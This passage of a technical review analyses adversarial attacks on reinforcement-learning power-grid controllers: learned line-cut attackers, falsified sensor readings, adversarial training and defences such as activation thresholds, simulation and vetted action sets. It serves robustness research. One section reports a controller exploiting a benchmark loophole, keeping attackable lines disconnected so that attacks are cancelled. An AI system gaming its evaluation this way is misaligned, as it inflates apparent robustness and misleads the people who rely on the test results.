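For the second version, Pan and colleagues trained KAIST for 100 epochs (rounds of training) without cuts and then for another 100 with a fixed attacker cutting lines. They trained in two stages because learning had been difficult when they started with an untrained agent. They repeated the procedure with the two random attackers and tested every version on the 36-substation grid.

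| Cuts in training | Tested without cuts | Random cuts | Random, favouring loaded lines | Learned cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against learned cuts made the agent survive seven times as long under those cuts. It also helped on an intact grid, where the agent completed all ten scenarios. Training with random cuts gave no protection against the learned attacker. Agents trained that way lasted 24 and 39 steps, compared with 46 for the agent that had seen no cuts, and these differences are within the noise. Extra training time alone therefore does not explain the improvement from learned cuts.

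The improved agent is still far from safe. It lasted just under 28 hours when a learned attacker cut lines, and its score of −39 was well below that of a do-nothing agent on an undisturbed grid.

The 333 steps may also overstate the agent's robustness, because the test used the same attacker as training and did not let it adapt to the new agent. A new attacker trained against the improved agent might find other weak points. Pan and colleagues leave repeated rounds of training between agent and attacker to future work. The agent's gains were not limited to the attacker it trained against, though, since it also lasted several times longer under both kinds of random cut.

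### The missing do-nothing agent

Pan and colleagues ran a do-nothing agent on the undisturbed grid to set the zero point of their scoring scale, but they did not run it under the line cuts. Readers therefore cannot tell from the survival figures whether poor survival is due to a weak agent or to a grid weakened by the cuts.

If a do-nothing agent lasted 40 steps under the learned cuts, KAIST's 35 steps would mean that its switching achieved nothing and the cut caused the failure. The remedy would then be a stronger grid or a better-prepared agent. If the do-nothing agent lasted 300 steps, KAIST's own reaction to the cut would have caused most of the loss, and the agent would need to intervene less.

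The improved KAIST agent lasted 333 steps on the same grid against the same attacker, so better switching could have delayed the original agent's blackouts, which came after 46 steps, by a day. This comparison does not show whether the original agent did better or worse than no agent. There is no similar comparison for PARL, which ran on another version of the grid.

### The opponent in the NeurIPS 2020 contest

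The scores from the NeurIPS 2020 robustness track include a do-nothing agent tested under line cuts. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes the opponent that RTE built for the track. The opponent cuts one of ten lines for four hours, once in each 24-hour period, at a random time. These lines also go out for planned maintenance, so contestants' agents had already experienced outages on them.

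The opponent weights each line by its present loading divided by its average loading, so it favours lines that carry more than usual. A line at 90% that averages 60% gets a weight of 1.5, and a line at 80% that averages 80% gets 1. The attacks thus tend to hit stressed lines without always hitting the same ones. Omnes and colleagues considered training an opponent but lacked reliable and varied agents to train it on. Pan and colleagues trained one ten months later.

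Omnes and colleagues ran agents from both 2020 contests under both sets of test conditions to see how much training against the opponent helped. In each column, 0 is the score of a do-nothing agent under the same conditions.

| Agent | Opponent in its contest | Score without cuts | Score with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL (Baidu) | yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Huawei | yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| Third place, NeurIPS | yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
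| Baidu's WCCI entry | no | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Reconnects lines only | – | 25.75 | 10.76 |

Baidu's earlier agent came from the contest without an opponent, so it was unprepared for line cuts. It lost two thirds of its score when an opponent made one cut a day, but it still did better than doing nothing. This makes it more plausible that the KAIST agent also helped under mild attacks. The result is little evidence of how agents perform under the harsher attacks by Pan and colleagues.

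The comparison suggests that training with line cuts helps, but it rests on a single strong agent from the earlier contest, as Omnes and colleagues acknowledge. The agents also differed in other ways. Marot and colleagues report that Baidu's switch to evolutionary training, which selects among many variants of a network, raised its score by 10 points. The test by Pan and colleagues is better controlled because it changed only the attacker used in training.

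An agent can survive a cut by keeping the grid ready for it or by acting well afterwards. Omnes and colleagues measured readiness separately. At each step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and recorded Sᵢ = 1 if no line overloaded and 0 otherwise. They sorted the ten results from worst to best and added them up with weights that fall steeply:

R = Σ wⱼ · S₍ⱼ₎, with wⱼ = exp(−λ (j − 1) / (n − 1)).

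Here n is the number of lines, and they chose λ so that the worst fifth of the cuts carries 95% of the total weight. With ten lines, the worst cut gets a weight of 1, the next about 0.22 and the third 0.05. A grid that withstood nine of the ten cuts would therefore score only 22% of the maximum.

PARL had the highest readiness in almost every scenario. For each of the ten lines, a cut was less likely to cause an overload under PARL than under an agent that only reconnects lines. The other two NeurIPS agents scored well but were barely more ready than that simple agent. Omnes and colleagues believe that these two agents relied on acting after the cut.

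### Opponents since 2024

Running a do-nothing agent on the same attacked scenarios shows how many blackouts a controller prevents. In a 2026 benchmark, Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested their controller on 764 week-long scenarios on a grid with 118 substations, where an opponent in each of three regions cut a line roughly every 32 hours. The controller completed 706 scenarios and a do-nothing agent completed 152. Without the controller, the grid would have failed in about four in five scenarios, and the controller prevented most of those blackouts.

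Part of the controller's success came from a loophole. The benchmark cancels an attack in a region if one of the attackable lines there is already out of service, so the controller keeps one such line in each region disconnected whenever the grid can spare it. It faced 62 cuts in total, compared with 2,378 when this trick was switched off. It still completed 679 scenarios without the trick, so it can cope with real cuts too. Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out that an attacker free to choose another line could exploit the capacity lost by keeping these lines disconnected, and they call for tests with adaptive attackers.

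The organisers of the 2021 contest had foreseen this kind of problem. *Learning to run a power network with trust*, their paper on that contest, lists unpredictability among the principles for a good opponent, so that agents do not learn and adapt to its behaviour. Another principle is fairness, so every contestant faced cuts at the same times and of the same length, though not necessarily on the same lines.

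The loophole also reversed an earlier result. In 2020, an agent that only reconnected lines did better than one that did nothing. On the 2026 benchmark, the reconnecting agent completed 92 scenarios, 60 fewer than the do-nothing agent, because each reconnection exposed the region to another attack. It faced 3,513 cuts, compared with 1,226 for the do-nothing agent. Two agents can therefore face different numbers of cuts under the same attack schedule, so a fair comparison has to report the number for each.

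Other work supports the finding that line cuts during training help agents even on an intact grid. Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, trained agents on a grid of five substations with and without an opponent. They counted the training steps agents needed to reliably complete a week without cuts. For agents that receive the grid as a graph of its substations, training with the opponent typically reduced this number from about 0.8 million to 0.1 million. A do-nothing agent completed 3 of the 20 scenarios. The study reports performance under cuts only for agents trained with the opponent, so it doesn't show how much that training improved their performance under cuts.

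The evidence that agents survive line cuts is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Bensalah and colleagues (2025), in *A cascading policy learning framework for enhancing power grid resilience*, trained one agent with three learning methods in turn and tested it on the 36-substation grid against the NeurIPS-style opponent. The agent lasted at least 24 hours in 84 of 100 scenarios, but at one cut a day, a 24-hour test contains only about one attack. The study also has no do-nothing agent for comparison. It attributes six of the 16 failures to coordinated attacks on several lines at one substation, which an opponent limited to one four-hour cut a day could not have carried out.

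Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested the 14-substation grid with and without their agent. They removed one to five lines at the start, raised the load by 25% and let an opponent cut more lines at every step. Without the agent, average survival (apparently in steps) fell from 70.2 after one initial loss to 0.93 after five. With the agent, it rose from 95.1 to 99.1. It is hard to see why a grid should last longer after losing more lines. The opponent's rule, as printed, would also disconnect every line whenever none was heavily loaded, and no agent could survive that. The experiment needs to be rerun before anyone relies on the result.

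The choice of reward, like the choice of opponent, may help agents withstand line cuts. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues, 2025) rewarded agents on the five-substation grid for spare line capacity, staying close to the original topology and switching rarely. These agents were 30% more successful at preventing grid failure under random cuts than agents rewarded for spare capacity alone. The comparison used the longest-lasting of several policies from each training run, which may account for part of the gain.

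### Would this training protect against false readings?

None of these studies of training with opponents tested its agents on falsified readings, but there is reason to expect the training to help somewhat. If a false reading leads an agent to open a line, the grid is left in the same state as if an attacker had cut it. An agent that keeps enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any line would also survive that mistake. The PARL agent prepares for cuts, which could protect it in this way. An agent that relies on responding after a line is lost would have to choose its response using readings that may still be false.

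Training on line cuts could also make an agent easier to deceive, because the readings in those episodes are always accurate and a fast response helps. An attacker could falsify the readings so that a working line appears disconnected and its neighbours appear overloaded. The agent might then make a change that the real grid does not need, such as splitting a substation, which can do more damage than losing a line.

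Existing attacks on readings give only limited evidence of whether training with line cuts also protects agents against false readings. False readings misled the curriculum agent and probably PARL, so a background in the robustness track evidently did not make such agents immune. The training may still have reduced the harm, because neither Tjhay and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues tested the same agent trained without cuts. A direct test could give identical false readings to the two versions of KAIST that Pan and colleagues produced, and run a do-nothing agent in the same scenarios for comparison.

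## Why some agents fail sooner than others

None of the attack studies gave the same false readings to two versions of an agent that differed in only one feature. Explanations for why some agents fail sooner therefore rest on comparisons between agents that differ in many ways, and on tests with accurate readings. The best-supported explanation is that the actions available to an agent affect how soon it fails, and the evidence for this comes from tests that cut power lines.

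### The attacked agents side by side

In the table, "practice" means that the attacker could run an agent repeatedly in the simulator and learn from the outcome.

| Agent | Substations | Attack | Attacker's access | Result, before → after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN | probably 14 | False readings, calculated | Queries | 17.9 → 4.9 steps | Chen, Arnold and colleagues |
| Deep Q-network | 14 and 118 | False readings, one sign step | Parameters | 32.1% of performance lost | Zheng and colleagues |
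| L2RPN winners | several grids | False readings, physically consistent | Limited | over 10% of performance lost | Zeng and colleagues |
| Curriculum | 14 | Random faults (80% chance of a new one at each step) | None | over 90% of normal survival | Tjhay and colleagues |
| Curriculum | 14 | False readings, calculated, within 10% | Queries | over 90% of normal survival | Tjhay and colleagues |
| Curriculum | 14 | False readings, learned | Practice | under 30% of normal survival | Tjhay and colleagues |
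| KAIST | 14 | Learned line cuts | Practice | 813 → 160 steps | Pan and colleagues |
| KAIST | 36 | Learned line cuts | Practice | 738 → 35 steps | Pan and colleagues |
| PARL | 36 | Learned line cuts | Practice | 864 → 7 steps | Pan and colleagues |
| KAIST | 36 | Worst of three learned attackers | Practice | 790 → 18 steps | Pan and colleagues |
| NANYANG | 36 | Worst of three learned attackers | Practice | 451 → 98 steps | Pan and colleagues |
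| D3QN | 36 | Worst of three learned attackers | Practice | 128 → 25 steps | Pan and colleagues |

Only the last three rows allow a direct comparison between agents, because KAIST, NANYANG and the D3QN agent faced the same three attackers on the same grid. NANYANG lasted longest, and the other two lasted about as long as each other. The three curriculum rows show different attacks on one agent. The remaining rows cannot be compared directly with any others because they differ in grid, scoring or both.

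The D3QN agent in the first row and the curriculum agent faced the same kind of query-based attack, but they are hard to compare because the D3QN agent was already failing on correct readings. The missing bound in one study and the possible sign error in the other also make it hard to compare the strength of the two attacks.

### How the five agents choose an action

The KAIST agent acts only when the grid is in danger. Yoon and colleagues gave it a hierarchical policy, in which one level chooses a target topology and another determines the switching needed to reach it. The agent evaluates each option by its "afterstate", the state of the grid after the agent switches but before load and generation change. It uses a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of the grid.

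PARL relies on simulation. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management*, describe a plain network of four layers that ranks the possible actions. The agent simulates the top 100, discards any that break the rules, and takes the one with the lowest predicted peak loading:

a = argmin over the candidates of maxᵢ ρ̂ᵢ(a),

where ρ̂ᵢ(a) is the simulated loading of line i after action a. Ordinary training cannot pass gradients through the simulation, so the team added random noise to the network's parameters, ran many noisy copies, and moved the parameters towards the copies that scored well.

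The curriculum agent described in *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) learns from a rule-based program. A "Teacher" simulates all 66,918 topology actions whenever a line passes 92.5% of its limit, and records the best. The developers keep the actions recorded most often, and a rule-based "Tutor" uses this shorter list to run the grid. A neural network learns to imitate the Tutor, and PPO then refines the network. The finished agent does nothing below 90% loading. Above that, it ranks its actions and checks them in order until it finds a suitable one.

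NANYANG consists of two agents and uses the action from whichever has the higher expected reward in the current state. The plain D3QN agent has one network. In the example code from L2RPN Baselines, it converts the observation into a list of numbers and uses that list to choose an action.

### How agents fail on accurate readings

Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues collected almost 40,000 failures without false readings for *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024). They ran a do-nothing agent and two agents related to the curriculum agent through 1,662 week-long scenarios, ten times each, on a 118-substation grid. An opponent cut lines during these runs, so they are a baseline for false readings but not for line cuts.

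The do-nothing agent failed in 99% of its runs and the two trained agents in 70% and 69%. The study sorted the failures into five groups by the state of the grid one step before the run ended. The table gives each group's share of each agent's failures.

| Distinctive feature before failure | Do-nothing | Acts above 95% loading | Also seeks better topologies from 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many changed substations | 10% | 61% | 58% |
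| Many disconnected lines | 56% | 12% | 12% |
| Lower consumption | 26% | 19% | 22% |
| Higher flows on lines | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Higher generation | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The first row doesn't show that trained agents cause their own blackouts by switching too much. Its group includes 1,573 of the do-nothing agent's failures, and that agent never switches anything. The group also has the longest median survival, 496 steps, and an agent that keeps the grid running for longer has more time to change substations.

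Grids in this group gave little warning before they failed. One step before failure, their most heavily loaded line averaged 103% of its limit, compared with 143% in the group with many disconnected lines. A false reading that is 10% too low would show 103% as 93%, so even a modest attack could hide this final overload from an agent that acts only when a line reaches 95%.

About a tenth of all the failures occur when the opponent cuts the line between substations 21 and 22. The remaining lines in that corner then overload, and the grid fails within three steps whatever the agent does. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout, but their filter could have missed cuts that take two or three steps to end the episode. PARL's average of seven steps may therefore reflect a cut that no agent could survive. Such a cut is less likely to explain KAIST's early failures,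 because its retrained version lasted much longer on the same grid.

### Acting only when a line nears its limit

An activation threshold helps a great deal when readings are accurate, as the RL2Grid benchmark showed on the 14-substation grid. Van der Sar and colleagues also tested activation thresholds, but not with false readings.

How much the rule protects an agent under attack depends on where the threshold lies. Suppose the agent acts once a loading reads τ or more, and the attacker can change each loading by a share ε. A line with true loading ρ can escape notice if

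ρ(1 − ε) < τ,

and the attacker can trigger the agent without need if

ρ(1 + ε) ≥ τ.

The attacker can therefore hide a real overload only if τ is greater than 1 − ε. With a bound of 10%, a threshold of 95% lets the attacker hide loadings of up to 105.6%, while a threshold of 90% prevents it from hiding any loading above 100%. But the lower threshold also lets the attacker trigger the agent at true loadings as low as 81.8%, instead of 86.4%.

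This may partly explain why the curriculum agent coped well with calculated changes of up to 10%. If the attacked version kept the 90% threshold, the attack could not have hidden an overload from it. Tjhay and colleagues say the attack falsified generation, load and line flow readings, but do not specify whether these include the loading that triggers the rule. If they do not, the rule used correct data throughout.

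An agent could also compare the loadings with Grid2Op's overload counters. If a line reads 94% while its counter stands at 1, the two contradict each other, because the counter returns to zero once the line is back within its limit. Lehna and colleagues trained a program to predict failures, and such counters made up 16 of its 30 most useful inputs. In 87% of cases, the program correctly distinguished grids about to fail from those that survived. The researchers suggest using such predictions instead of a fixed threshold to decide when an agent should act. An attacker who also falsified the counters would defeat both the comparison and the predictions.

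The threshold plausibly protects agents from small false readings, but it does not explain the results under line cuts, because a cut that overloads a line pushes its load past any of these thresholds. Waiting may even do harm by leaving the grid unprepared, although the agent that started looking for better topologies at 85% load failed only slightly less often than the one that waited until 95%.

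### Simulating actions before choosing one

How well simulation protects an agent from false readings depends on which data the attacker can alter. Grid2Op's "simulate" function relies on forecast values, as Lehna and colleagues noted in 2023. If an attacker changed only the neural network's inputs, the agent would still have an uncorrupted simulation. Altering the forecasts or the recorded switch positions as well would corrupt the simulation too.

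The attack papers do not make clear which of these happened. Chen, Arnold and colleagues placed a layer of software between the simulator and the agent, and Tjhay and colleagues altered the agent's input. Neither study mentions the simulation function.

Even a corrupted simulation can be useful if the errors are small. Suppose the three identical lines from the earlier cascade, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, carry 210 megawatts in total. Opening one would load the other two to 105%, and an accurate simulation would show the overload. If every load and generator in the forecast were 10% too low, the simulated loading would be 94.5% and the agent might open the line. At a total of 240 megawatts, the simulation would still show 108% instead of the true 120%, and the agent could reject the action. In this example, the error conceals only overloads of up to about 111%, whereas setting readings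 to zero can conceal overloads of any size.

The curriculum agent's results would fit such a check. When each step had an 80% chance of a new random fault, the faults changed 26.6 of the agent's actions per 1,000 steps, but the agent still survived over 90% as long as normal. The learned attacker changed 53.4 actions per 1,000 steps but ended episodes much sooner, so it changed at least a third fewer actions per episode than the random faults did. The number of changed actions therefore cannot explain the damage, and the learned attacker must have caused more harmful changes or timed them better. An accurate simulation would screen out many of the harmful actions that random faults might cause, but the results would look the same if most actions on this grid were harmless anyway.

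Even if an agent's simulations are accurate, an attacker can get around them. The attacker can hide an overload, so the agent stays idle and never simulates anything. The attacker can also steer the agent towards an action that causes an overload only hours later, which the simulation misses because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, it predicts only one step ahead.

In tests of PARL, simulating candidate actions improved the agent's ordinary performance. With only one candidate, and so no choice to make, PARL did about as well as earlier reinforcement learning methods, and it improved steadily as the number of candidates grew. But when a learned attacker chose which lines to cut, PARL lasted seven steps despite simulating 100 candidates at a time. Simulation cannot find a remedy that is missing from the candidates or doesn't exist. It remains a plausible defence against false readings, but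 the results don't support the idea that it protects an agent from the worst line cuts.

### A small, hand-picked action set

Researchers have tested only one explanation under attack, the choice of actions, and only against the mild opponent from the 2020 robustness track. Lehna and colleagues started with the Tutor, which has a list of 208 actions and scored 38.4 on average over 30 random seeds. They then added 300 actions that keep the grid stable even if a line is lost, and gave these priority. The score rose to 41.9, a statistically significant gain. Returning the substations to their original arrangement in quiet periods raised it to 48.9.

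The longer list did better, so a short list is not an advantage in itself. Performance seems to depend on whether the list contains good responses to the loss of a line. Learning added almost nothing to the score. The trained agent scored 49.1 with the same 508 actions, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rule-based version, though it reached its decisions faster.

A vetted list could plausibly limit the harm from false readings too, because an attacker cannot make the agent take an action that its developers have removed. But although each action the Teacher selected was the best available response to some stressed grid, it may be a terrible response to another, and an attacker can try to trick the agent into using it there.

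The curriculum agent's result against false readings does not test this idea. Tjhay and colleagues used the 14-substation grid, which has far fewer busbar actions in total, so their version of the agent cannot have had the 508 actions designed for the larger grid. A useful experiment would be to give the same false readings to agents with short and long action lists.

### Combining two agents

NANYANG's two-agent design plausibly explains its lead under line cuts. Pan and colleagues suggested this explanation, citing gains from combining models in other fields, but did not test either agent alone. When readings are accurate, one agent may respond well to a cut that the other handles badly.

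Alternatively, the 98 steps NANYANG survived may simply be how long the grid lasts after the cuts with no agent acting, since NANYANG did little better than a do-nothing agent on an intact grid. L2RPN Baselines' *External Contributions*, a list of competition entries, puts the team ninth at the later NeurIPS 2020 competition, but this does little to settle the question.

There is no evidence that the design protects against false readings, and it might even be a weakness. Suppose the first agent assigns a value of 6.2 to a safe action and the second assigns 6.0 to a harmful one. If NANYANG takes the action with the higher value, an attacker could cause the harmful action with a false reading that raises the second agent's estimate by 0.3, without changing the first agent's.

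Averaging the two agents' estimates would be safer in this case. Suppose the second agent values the safe action at 5.8 and the first values the harmful one at 4.0. The average is then 6.0 for the safe action and 5.0 for the harmful one, and the attacker would have to raise the second agent's estimate of the harmful action by more than 2.0 to make it rank above the safe one.

The idea would be easy to test. *NeurIPS 2020 L2RPN Comp An Approach*, a public code repository inspired by NANYANG, pairs two agents with different strategies and builds on the standard D3QN code. Researchers could attack each agent separately and then the two together, with a do-nothing agent as a control.

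### The structure of the neural network

The attack results do not show that one type of neural network withstands attacks better than another. The KAIST agent uses a graph network and the PARL agent a plain one, and both collapsed when a trained attacker chose which lines to cut. The two agents also differ in training, simulation and grid, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the network.

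*A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (September 2026) is the best-controlled comparison of neural networks, but it used only accurate readings. It tested ten ways of representing the 14-substation grid as a graph, along with a plain network that receives the same grid as a flat list, and kept the training algorithm and available actions the same. Agents with the best graph, which has one node for each busbar in use, completed 96.7% of the test episodes. Agents with the plain network completed 92.9%, and those with the worst graph, which has a node for every piece of equipment, completed 86.7%.

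With five training runs per design, the gap between the best graph and the plain network is about 1.3 standard errors and could be chance. The gap between the best and worst graphs is almost five standard errors, so how the researchers drew the graph mattered more than whether they used one.

Using a graph network could make an agent more or less vulnerable to false readings. The graph networks in this study average over all nodes before choosing an action, which could dilute a single false reading but would not remove the effect of an attack that shifts many readings in the same direction. A false switch position could harm a graph network more than a plain one, because it changes which parts of the grid exchange information.

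Stable training is not evidence that an agent resists attacks either. When Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues trained agents against an opponent that cut power lines, rewards were lower but varied less between the five runs of each design. They took the smaller variation as a sign of more robust policies. It shows that training was repeatable, but five similar agents could all fail on the same false reading.

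The code for the September 2026 comparison is public, and its agents differ only in how they process the grid. Giving them the same false readings would show whether this difference matters under attack.
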